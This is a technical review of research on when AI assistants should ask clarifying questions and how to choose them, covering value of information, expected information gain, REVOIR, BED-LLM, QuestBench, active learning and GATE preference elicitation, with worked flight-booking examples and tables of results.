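REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions, since the methods differ little in correctness. With the lowest word limit, it matched ReAct with half as many questions, though it used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). REIGN with the highest limit asked nine questions, compared with fewer than six for REVOIR, and scored no better. REIGN kept asking as long as the answers reduced its uncertainty, whether or not they improved the reply. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the entropy threshold also came close to REVOIR's correctness but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

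When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as before. The total of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven word limits, but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the lowest. With the entropy threshold, the number of questions more than doubled, because the threshold doesn't account for mistakes mattering less when the user can correct them.

With the lowest word limit and a final answer, REVOIR asked about two questions and scored only 0.04 points higher on correctness than answering immediately. If each question burdens the user by more than about 0.02 on the same scale, answering immediately is better than every setting of REVOIR in this version of the test. There was little room to improve, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.62 even when it could see the reference answer and only had to reword it.

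CondAmbigQA also contains only ambiguous questions, so it can't show whether REVOIR asks for clarification when a question is already clear. A wrong answer scores close to zero with no further penalty, unlike the −20 for a non-refundable ticket. The test therefore has no cases where mistakes do serious harm, which is when asking is most valuable.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

An alternative to REVOIR is to let a reasoning model think for longer and decide for itself whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this by running ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve steadily. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

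They infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether a question would help. The prompt may have contributed by limiting questions to cases where clarification would "substantially help". A model cannot work out by reasoning alone which film a particular user has in mind, so the extra reasoning did not make questions unnecessary. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the answer was final, even though its model calls used no extended reasoning, so at least some of the missing questions would have been worth asking.

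### Results on household tasks

ADAPT, the second test, is a text simulation of a household robot that prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". The score is the percentage of these preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could also ask while cooking. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B.

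| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

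*Results reported by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who took the figures for the other methods from the original ADAPT study.*

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when its prompt included other people's complete preference profiles as examples, compared with about 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. For the "familiar" group, the examples also included the profile of the person being served, so the 56% for new people is the fairer figure. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, which still beats the fine-tuned model and roughly matches the result of asking 22 questions.

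It is less clear how much of this comes from weighing the value of each question. The results in the table are for a version of REVOIR that keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the person avoids dairy. Another version used the same decision rule but weighed complete profiles against one another. Without examples, that version asked roughly as many questions but satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. So the decision rule alone was not enough, and the way REVOIR represents the user's likely preferences made a large difference. The reported results don't include a version that keeps the separate probabilities but always asks two questions, which would show what the rule adds.

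### Where the estimates can fail

Language models played the users in both tests. To check the simulated user for CondAmbigQA, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people from their university to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users may therefore make fewer corrections than simulated ones, which would strengthen the case for acting first.

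Real users also give unhelpful replies. If a fifth of users answer "California or Costa Rica?" with "whatever you think", the value of information for the non-refundable ticket falls by a fifth, from 9 to 7.2. In one experiment, the simulated user gave replies like this to a fifth of the questions, which REVOIR's model of the user didn't account for. With both Llama models, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when the first answer was final. This suggests that the method tolerates some errors in its user model, though real people's behavior is much more complex than one kind of random inattention.

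REVOIR's other main limitation is that it looks only one step ahead. It values a question as if the assistant had to act straight after the answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a user might mean either San Jose and either of two Fridays, with all four combinations equally likely and no refunds. Doing nothing is worth 0, and booking now has an expected value of −12.5. If the assistant learns only the city, it still has an even chance of choosing the wrong Friday, so booking is worth −5 and doing nothing is still best. Each question therefore has a value of zero on its own, and an assistant with one-step lookahead would neither ask nor book. But asking both questions would lead to the right ticket, worth 10 − 2 = 8. Putting both questions in one message solves this case, if the model generates that option.

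### Whether people weigh uncertainty and stakes together

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested in two experiments whether people make this trade-off when they talk to each other. If they do, they may expect an assistant to do the same.

In the first experiment, 125 participants read short scenes and chose a reply. In one scene, a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar has either four drinks or eight, half of them alcoholic. The customer is either equally likely to want an alcoholic or a non-alcoholic drink, or almost certain to want one of the two kinds. The bartender can list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer is looking for.

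With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they listed everything more often instead. They seem to have asked questions to avoid giving a long answer, and skipped the question when the full answer was short.

The second experiment was about actions. Another 120 people imagined a friend saying something like "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. A mistake was trivial in some scenes, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

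Going from one possible action to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but going from two to three made no difference. Higher stakes raised that rating by only 4 or 5 points. However, participants became steadily less willing to act as the number of options grew. Tsvilodub and colleagues see this as a two-stage process, in which people first decide whether they know enough to act and only then compare the available actions.

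They conclude that people ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. They modeled this for the bar scenes using *expected regret*, which is how much worse, on average, the best available action is than what the person would do with full information. Expected regret equals the value of information for a question that resolves all uncertainty, so it would be 9 for the non-refundable ticket and 0.6 for the changeable one. Their model fitted the choices better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or the effort of a long answer.

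The evidence that the two factors work together comes mostly from the bar scenes, where the downside was the effort of listing drinks. When the downside was the harm from a mistake, uncertainty raised the rating for asking almost equally at high stakes (21 points) and low stakes (19 points). People in these scenes considered both factors, but they reacted much more to whether there was any doubt than to how bad a mistake would be. An assistant that imitated them would probably ask too often about trivial matters. Neither experiment varied the burden of asking, so they can't show whether a greater burden makes people ask less.

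### Covering several readings in one reply

The bartender who lists all four drinks avoids both guessing and asking. An assistant can do the same when it is giving information. How well this works depends on how much the extra material burdens the user. Suppose someone only wants to see Friday fares to San Jose, the right list is worth 10, and each list the user has to skip lowers the value by 0.3. Showing fares for both cities is worth 9.7, compared with 9 for asking. With four possible cities, showing them all is worth 9.1, and with five it is worth 8.8, so asking is better. This matches the pattern in the bar experiment.

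Chat models don't do this reliably without training. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to give up to five answers, each labelled with the interpretation behind it. In one task, the model turns requests into database queries. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" needs one query if the budget applies to both genres and another if it applies only to thrillers. The model can give both queries, and the user can pick the right one by its label.

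One study used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it examples to copy. On ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of valid answers that the model covered. On clear questions, the reward was higher when the model added fewer unnecessary answers. Training therefore needed only the valid answers to each question, not written interpretations or clarifying questions.

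The model found every valid query for 4% of the ambiguous database questions before training and 74% after. GPT-5.4, a much larger model that was instructed to list interpretations but had no special training, reached 16% at its highest reasoning effort. On questions about short passages of text, the trained model found every valid answer 61% of the time, up from 46%. But it also offered alternatives when questions about the passages were clear. It included the right answer to these questions 91% of the time, but only 41% of the answers it listed were correct. Users with clear questions would often have to read interpretations they didn't intend.

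Saparina and Lapata also compared listing the answers directly with asking a clarifying question. In their main test of asking, one model wrote the question, another gave every reply a user might make, and the first model answered each reply. The best version found all valid answers for 55% of the ambiguous passage questions and 63% of the database questions, compared with 61% and 74% for listing the answers directly. The questions sometimes addressed the wrong ambiguity, and the simulated users sometimes missed a plausible reply.

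This comparison favours listing, because they had trained the model to list interpretations but not to ask about them. They also report a higher score than ACT, a method that trains models to ask (83.0 against 75.1 for similarity to the reference answers), but ACT used an older base model. More importantly, a reply can score well on these measures by containing the right answer, however much work it takes to find it.

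The same problem appeared in the REVOIR experiments. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was allowed to reason and answered without asking anything, it outscored every method that could ask. Its answer to the question about *Miracle on 34th Street* listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two sets of television versions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that their grading didn't penalize length or material irrelevant to the user's intent, so the model lost no points for including extra answers.

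One clear advantage of listing the options over asking an open question is that the user doesn't need to know them already. In an example from Saparina and Lapata, someone asks which other state ruled Silesia, a Central European region that several states have held. If the assistant asks "Do you mean in the 9th century?", a user who hasn't read the passage may only be able to say "no", which leaves several possibilities. A list of three states with their periods lets the user recognize the right one.

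Covering several readings is therefore better than asking when there are only a few, each answer is short, and the user can easily tell them apart. It works poorly when there are many readings or each answer takes long to produce or check. In AmbigQA, about 7% of questions have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. Before a booking, the assistant can still look up fares to both cities and show them with the question.

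Saparina and Lapata think the best approach is probably a mixture, in which the assistant offers its interpretations as multiple-choice options and lets the user type something else if none fits. They did not test which format people prefer.

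## Choosing which question to ask

An assistant that has decided to ask about the San Jose flight could ask about the city, the departure time or the seat. Some answers would rule out more interpretations of the request than others. Much of the research compares candidate questions by their expected information gain, a measure the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments.

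### Measuring what an answer would reveal

expected information gain = entropy over the readings now − average entropy over the readings after the answer

The average weights each possible answer by how likely the user is to give it.

Suppose a request has eight equally likely readings, so its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits them into two groups of four leaves 2 bits of entropy whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A question about a single reading gets a "yes" one time in eight, leaving no uncertainty, and a "no" seven times in eight, leaving seven readings, or log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so this question gains only 0.54 bits. Three halving questions always find the right reading, while checking the readings one by one takes more than four questions on average.

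The same quantity has a second formula, which is often easier to calculate because a short question has few possible answers while a request may have very many readings:

expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the reading is known

For "California or Costa Rica?" the last term is zero because the user's intent determines the answer, so the gain equals the entropy of the answer, 0.88 bits.

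The last term matters when people with the same intent might answer differently. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 20 Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something, here a famous person, and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. In the paper's example, "Is this person European?" yields 0.80 bits of information, because it divides the candidates evenly and the answer is clear for most of them. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as hard to predict, but the question yields only 0.01 bits because the answer would be just as uncertain if the guesser knew who the person was.

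### When the more informative question is less useful

Suppose the San Jose user hasn't said when they want to leave either. Morning and evening are equally likely for both cities, and a flight at the wrong time is worth 1 point less. The ticket is non-refundable and each question deducts 1 point, as before.

| | "California or Costa Rica?" | "Morning or evening?" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
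| Expected result without the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected result with the answer | 9.5 | 1 |
| Value of information | 9 | 0.5 |
| Value minus the cost of asking | 8 | −0.5 |

Booking a California flight at a random time is worth 0.5 points, which is the 1 point from the earlier example minus half a point for the chance that the time is wrong. Asking about the time would recover only that half point, which is less than the penalty for asking. An assistant that ranked questions by information gain would still ask about the time first.

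A question needs some information gain to be useful, since otherwise no answer would change the best action, but a large gain doesn't guarantee this. A partial remedy is to count two readings of a request as one if they call for the same response. For coding requests, Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty over a program's output rather than its text, since many different programs do the same thing. This removes differences that don't matter at all, but it doesn't discount those that matter only a little, so the departure time would still count as a full bit.

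Information gain has two advantages over the value of information. It doesn't require the assistant to estimate how good or bad each outcome would be, and it can be positive for questions that are useful only in combination. In the earlier example with two San Joses and two Fridays, neither question had any value on its own, but each had an information gain of 1 bit, so an assistant guided by information gain would ask both. Information gain is therefore a reasonable way to rank questions when all mistakes are about equally bad, but whether to ask at all still depends on the stakes.

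### Estimating the gain with a language model

The San Jose request has a short list of readings, but a request to write a program could have thousands. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, work from a sample instead:

1. The model drafts a varied set of solutions that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
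3. For each draft, it works out how a user who wanted that draft would answer each question.
4. It calculates the entropy of the answers to each question, treating all the drafts as equally likely.
5. It asks the question with the highest entropy, adds the user's answer to the request and starts again.

They tested this on a ten-question version of the guessing game with 15 animals, using 20 drafts and five candidate questions per turn. At the end, the model ranked ten guesses, scoring 10 if the right animal was at the top and 0 if it was missing. GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 with this method, 5.1 when it chose among five questions by its own judgement, and 4.9 when it wrote only one question. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8, 6.6 and 5.5, so the better model did almost as well using its own judgement as it did with the calculation.

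When Kobalczyk and colleagues weighted the drafts by the model's own probabilities instead of equally, the scores fell to 4.1 and 6.0. They conclude that those probabilities are biased. But the 15 animals included a pangolin and an emperor scorpion, which few players would think of first, so the test favoured equal weights. Real requests are seldom spread so evenly. Equal weights would put the two readings of San Jose at 50–50, and would count a reading that one user in a thousand intends as heavily as the most common one.

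BED-LLM, the method from Choudhury and colleagues' paper, follows a similar loop but uses the full formula, including the term for unpredictable answers. It also has the model check every candidate against every earlier answer and discards those that don't fit, because language models often propose candidates that contradict the conversation. In one game, earlier answers had established that the person was male and known for work on civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini's list included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

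Choudhury and colleagues ran the full game on 100 targets in each of three categories, with another copy of the model answering the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoned first, then wrote it | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Picked from BED-LLM's candidate questions by judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
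| BED-LLM without the term for unpredictable answers | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

*Results from Choudhury and colleagues.*

Across six models and three categories, BED-LLM found the target 37 percentage points more often than the same models did when they wrote questions directly. But without filtering, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than when it wrote questions directly. Choosing a question by precise calculation can therefore work worse than having the model write one directly if the list of readings is bad.

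BED-LLM helped less in recommending films after five multiple-choice questions about a simulated user's taste. Without the term for unpredictable answers, it did no better than direct prompting on this task. Questions about taste often have answers that are hard to predict but irrelevant. For example, knowing a person's favourite ice cream doesn't help much in predicting which films they like.

These methods are also slow. With 20 drafts and five questions, Kobalczyk and colleagues' procedure takes about 125 model calls per turn in the guessing game, not counting the filtering, because the model has to answer every question for every draft. For coding requests, the assistant can run the draft programs to get the answers, so the same number of drafts and questions would take about 25 calls.

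### Training the calculation into the model

Another approach is to do the compute-heavy calculation during training, so that the model learns to write informative questions directly. Researchers call this *amortising* the calculation, since they do it once rather than on every request. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

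The models were trained on 20 Questions with about 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as fruit, rivers and monuments. In the first half of training, the reward depended only on whether the model guessed the target within its next three turns. The second half added a reward for each question's information gain, calculated much as in BED-LLM. Hartmann and colleagues introduced the rewards in this order because the untrained model rarely made a specific guess.

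They then tested the models on animals and plants, which were not training categories. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but raised the larger one's by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both trained models beat the researchers' own version of BED-LLM on animals but not on plants, and finished games 25 to 36 times faster. With the larger model, that version of BED-LLM did worse on animals than direct prompting, which never happened in Choudhury and colleagues' tests. BED-LLM's benefit may therefore depend on the model or on implementation details.

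The skill hardly carried over to MediQ, a test in which the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or other answer. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. Hartmann and colleagues left separating the effects of the two rewards to future work, so the improvement at 20 Questions may come partly from learning to guess sooner, which the smaller model did, rather than from asking more informative questions.

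### Making use of the answer

A good question helps only if the model then acts on the reply. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. One player, the captain, sees only part of an 8 × 8 grid and has at most 40 shots to sink the hidden ships. A partner sees the whole grid and answers yes-or-no questions. The captain can ask one before any shot, up to 15 per game. Forty-two people played 126 games, and language models then played on the same boards.

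Partners sometimes make mistakes, and even the human ones answered only 92.5% of questions correctly. Grand and colleagues include this in the calculation. If p is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and e is the probability that the partner gives the wrong answer, then

expected information gain = H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

where H(x) is the entropy of a split between x and 1 − x. With a 10% error rate, a question that divides the possibilities evenly gains 0.53 bits instead of 1. If one in ten users misread "California or Costa Rica?" and gave the wrong city, that question would gain 0.46 bits instead of 0.88.

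To choose a question, the system has the model write up to ten candidates, turns each into a short program, and runs the programs on many possible boards. This cut the share of questions that could reveal nothing new from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout, a small model, and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

But better questions alone hardly improved the models' play. Grand and colleagues scored each game from 0 to 1, with credit for hitting every ship square and for wasting few shots. Llama 4 Scout initially scored 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.45, and better questions added less than 0.03 to either score. The scores rose to 0.76 and 0.78 when the system also used all the answers so far to calculate where to shoot, and asked a question only when the answer would raise the chance of a hit by enough. GPT-5 scored 0.72 unaided. With all three changes, Llama 4 Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about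 1% of the cost.

The weaker models apparently couldn't use the answers to choose good moves on their own. An assistant has the same weakness if it asks which San Jose the user means, is told "Costa Rica", and still makes a booking for the one in California. A test that grades only the question would not detect this weakness.

GPT-5 didn't play significantly better when the system chose its questions or its shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest that the model may already do something similar internally. Like the human players, it asked about eight questions per game, while the two weaker models asked 14 or 15. The explicit calculation therefore seems most useful for small, cheap models. The calculation is also easier in Battleship than in most conversations, because a program can generate every kind of board the rules allow, and no such program exists for generating the things a user might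 want.

### Finding the one missing fact

For many requests, only one question will get the missing information. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, nobody can say how many she has left without knowing how many she started with. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) collected problems like this in logic, planning and school mathematics. Li, Kim and Wang removed facts from each problem so that a single question would be enough to solve it, and asked models to choose that question from a list. Some planning problems needed no question, and "No questions needed" was one of the options.

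The best models chose the right question in over 90% of the mathematics problems but only 50% of the logic problems and 47% of the planning problems. The logic and planning problems had about 40 options on average, compared with three or four for mathematics. An ordinary search program that searched back ten steps from the goal got 99.8% on logic and 94% on planning. Li and colleagues tested models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between June 2024 and March 2025, so current models probably score higher.

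Being able to solve a problem is not enough to know what to ask when a fact is missing. On planning problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve with the missing fact restored, it chose the right question only 54% of the time, slightly more than its 47% on all the planning problems. The difficulty of the problems therefore doesn't fully explain its wrong choices.

The evidence from the logic problems is weaker. GPT-4o chose the right question in 27% of them, even though it could apparently solve all 1,150 with the missing fact restored. But a model was counted as able to solve a problem if it got at least one completed version right, and each answer was either true or false. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, met this standard on 1,148 problems in one setting, so many of the passes were probably lucky guesses.

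### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions

A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit of information, while a choice between four equally likely options provides 2 bits and a choice between eight provides 3. If a request has eight possible interpretations, a user could therefore identify the right one by answering one eight-option question instead of three yes-or-no questions, but would have to read all eight options. Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions with a few possible answers that divide the interpretations evenly, as a compromise between the information gained and the user's effort.

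One experiment compared yes-or-no questions with open ones on programming tasks. One task asks for a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list of numbers. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [4, 3, 5], or remove every number that repeats and return [3]. A yes-or-no question gives an input and a proposed output, and asks whether the output is right. An open question gives only the input and asks what the output should be. The table shows the percentage of the model's programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

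| Tasks and model | Yes-or-no, written directly | Yes-or-no, highest gain | Open, written directly | Open, highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (simpler), GPT-3.5 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval (simpler), GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS (harder), GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS (harder), GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

*Results from Kobalczyk and colleagues.*

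On the harder tasks, open questions beat yes-or-no questions by 6 to 12 points. On the simpler tasks, the format made little difference once the method had picked the best question. But a reference program supplied all the answers. People get tired and make mistakes, and they would find it much easier to confirm an output than to work one out. The questions also helped for a reason unrelated to ambiguity, because the system discarded any program that failed the examples it had collected, including programs that were wrong.

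If "San Jose" could only mean the city in California or the one in Costa Rica, "Do you mean California?" and "California or Costa Rica?" provide the same information. If the user might also mean San Jose in the Philippines, a "no" to the yes-or-no question leaves two cities. An open question, "Which San Jose do you mean?", lets the user name a city that the assistant hasn't thought of. Its information gain is harder to calculate because the formula needs a list of possible answers. BED-LLM avoids this problem by asking only multiple-choice questions. Saparina and Lapata suggest a list of likely options plus room for another answer, which has most of the advantages of both multiple-choice and open questions.

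The format also affects which details are worth asking about. Knowing the departure time was worth only half a point, which didn't justify a separate question. But if the assistant is already asking about the city, adding "and would you prefer morning or evening?" is worthwhile as long as the extra words burden the user by less than half a point.

### How the choice of question goes wrong

Redundant questions are the easiest failure to find in conversation logs. Some reword an earlier question, and others ask for something an earlier answer already implies, such as whether a person was born in the 19th century when the user has said the 20th. If a question would have the same answer under every remaining interpretation of what the user means, it adds no information and the assistant can drop it.

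When users can't answer a question, they may say "I don't know", stay silent, or give a reply that barely changes the assistant's probabilities. The term for unpredictable answers accounts for only some of these questions. Suppose the assistant asks "SJC or SJO?", the codes of the two airports. Each destination has exactly one code, so the formula gives this question the full 0.88 bits, although many travellers wouldn't know which code is which. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat "I don't know" as random noise and leave it out of their calculation. A designer can include it by letting the simulated user give that reply and counting how often this happens.

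It is harder to notice when the list of candidates leaves out the true reading. Sometimes the omission is revealed because the filter removes every candidate or the user answers "neither". In the worst case, the user's answers happen to fit a wrong candidate, and the assistant confidently acts on it. The entropy is then close to zero, as it is for a model that knows of only one San Jose, and the mistake is discovered only when the user corrects it.

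These omissions are common because a model's samples tend to cluster. When Choudhury and colleagues independently sampled 200 candidates for a famous person, most were one of a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Asking for a varied list in a single prompt helps, especially when the list is short. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that the instruction raised their measure of diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for lists of 30.

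The assistant can also lose the true reading by trusting one answer too much. A strict filter permanently removes a reading after one contradictory reply, even if the user misread the question. Grand and colleagues instead give readings that don't fit less weight but keep them. If one in ten users gives the wrong city, there is only a 79% chance that a user who answers "Costa Rica" means Costa Rica, because many more users want California. The assistant should show that user the full destination and wait for confirmation before buying a non-refundable ticket.

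## Drawing out preferences the user has not put into words

The San Jose user knew which city they meant and could name it when the assistant asked. An assistant that handles all of a person's travel also has to learn preferences that apply across trips, such as how much the person would pay to avoid a stopover. Many users have never put these preferences into words, and some can't when asked.

A question that isn't worth asking for a single request can be worth asking if the answer reveals a standing preference. In the earlier example, knowing whether the user preferred a morning flight added half a point, and asking subtracted 1 point. If the same preference holds for the next ten bookings, the answer adds 5 points in total, so the assistant should ask.

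Standing preferences are also harder to check. The answer "California" settles a request, but someone who says they hate stopovers may still accept one to save $200. Researchers therefore test preference elicitation by asking the person to judge new examples after the questions, then comparing these judgements with the model's predictions.

### Examples that separate two preferences

Suppose a user's last five flights all left in the morning and were each the cheapest that day. The user may care about the time, the price or both, and offering another cheap morning flight wouldn't show which. Their reaction to a cheap evening flight would reveal much more.

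In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image and text classifiers. They call it *task ambiguity* because the training examples fit more than one task. For instance, a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles could be sorting by color or by shape. A person could settle this by labeling a blue square.

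They used *active learning*, in which the model chooses the examples that a person labels:

1. The model trains on a small set of labelled examples.
2. It then estimates the probability of each label for every example in a larger, unlabelled pool.
3. It picks the examples it is least confident about, meaning those whose most likely label has the lowest probability.
4. A person labels these examples, and the model trains again with the new labels included.

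If the model is 98% sure that one photo shows a waterbird and 55% sure about another, it asks about the second photo. In the experiments, the answers came from labels in existing data sets rather than from live users.

One of these data sets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photos pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training photos, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a model could classify most of them correctly from the background alone. In the test photos, the background matches the bird only half the time. On this and three other data sets, Tamkin and colleagues compared active learning with labelling randomly chosen examples.

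| Data set | Task | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | 11% | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Identify species in wildlife camera photos | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | Say whether a photo contains a person | 2% | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews | Predict the star rating from the text | 1% | 1.3 times |

*Active learning compared with random selection, from Tamkin and colleagues. The last column is for reaching the final accuracy of random selection.*

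Most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from photos of birds on the "wrong" background, where accuracy rose by 25% on average. The model asked about these photos far more often than it would have by chance, although nothing in the data marked them as unusual. Its advantage over random selection grew as these photos became rarer.

Active learning helped only models pretrained on a large, general collection of images or text. In image models without this pretraining, it made no difference or did harm. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already represent the bird and the background as separate features, which makes conflicts between the two easier to detect. *Plex* (2022) reports a similar benefit for other large pretrained image models, which needed roughly 20% to 30% fewer labels when they selected the examples. But even pretrained models did no better than random selection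 on tissue samples and satellite images, which look very different from the photos used in pretraining.

This kind of active learning has two further limits for an assistant. The model can only ask about examples already in the pool, and a label doesn't include the user's reason for it. If the user rejects a cheap evening flight, the assistant still doesn't know whether they dislike evening flights in general or had plans that night.

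### Letting the model write the questions

Language models can avoid both limits by inventing examples and asking for reasons. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They define the goal as finding a way of questioning that minimizes

average over users of (α × effort + β × disagreement)

Effort could be the number of words the user types or the minutes they spend. Disagreement is how far the model's predictions differ, on average, from the user's judgements on new cases. The weights α and β set how much effort and disagreement each count. For example, if α is 1 per minute and β is 100, five more minutes of questions are worthwhile only if they reduce disagreement by more than 0.05.

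This is the same trade-off as the one between the value of information and the cost of asking, but GATE doesn't calculate it. Li and colleagues simply gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write the most informative question it could. (A later method, STaR-GATE, trains models to ask useful questions instead.) They tried three types of question:

- **Invented examples.** The model makes up a case for the user to judge, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine".
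- **Yes-or-no questions.** These can cover a whole category at once, as in "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- **Open questions.** The model might ask what the user's hobbies are and why they enjoy them. The answers can reveal the most, but the questions may be too broad or too hard to answer.

Users could add as much detail as they liked to any answer. When GPT-4 asked one participant a yes-or-no question about which email addresses to allow, the participant replied that underscores were fine but plus signs were not. Such an answer can provide more information than a plain "yes" or "no", which provides at most 1 bit.

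In the conference version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that they also tried letting users converse freely with the model. The model tended to repeat itself or follow the user's latest remark and lose track of the task, so they restricted it to one type of question at a time.

### Comparing questions with written instructions

Li and colleagues tested GATE on three tasks with 388 people, most of them recruited online. Each participant spent up to five minutes describing their preferences with one method, then judged a set of test cases. For the first task, they said which of 16 online articles they would like to read. For the second, they said in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. For the third, they said which of 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses. GPT-4 predicted each person's judgements from what they had written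 or answered.

| Method | What participants did | Tasks | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences | All three | 86 |
| Random examples | Labelled random news articles | Articles only | 30 |
| Varied examples | Labelled articles taken in turn from 15 groups of similar articles | Articles only | 31 |
| GATE, invented examples | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up | All three | 80 |
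| GATE, yes-or-no | Answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions | All three | 80 |
| GATE, open | Answered GPT-4's open questions | All three | 81 |

For each test case, GPT-4 gave a probability that the participant would say "yes", and its score was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said "yes" and 0.2 when they said "no". Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved over GPT-4's score before it had any information about the participant. They reported the improvement at the end of the five minutes and a time-weighted measure that gives more credit to methods that improve the predictions sooner.

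All three types of question improved GPT-4's predictions on all three tasks. The improvement was statistically significant for every type on the articles and the moral question, but on the email addresses it was significant only for invented examples.

The comparison with written prompts was closer. GATE did better in 6 of 10 settings on the final measure and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted one. (Three types of question and three tasks would make nine settings, so the tenth is unclear.) Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on every task. But GATE's advantages over the other methods were significant only in some comparisons, all on the tasks about articles and email addresses.

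The conference version leaves out these counts and reports that open questions beat all the alternatives on articles and email addresses, and matched written prompts on the moral question. With only 19 to 31 people per method on each task, the study can't establish which type of question is best. But it gives reasonable evidence that five minutes of questions can work better than five minutes of writing, at least for learning what someone likes to read.

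GATE's advantage over written prompts is less convincing for email addresses, partly because the prompts were unusually poor. They made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. This could be noise, but some participants wrote down rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu".

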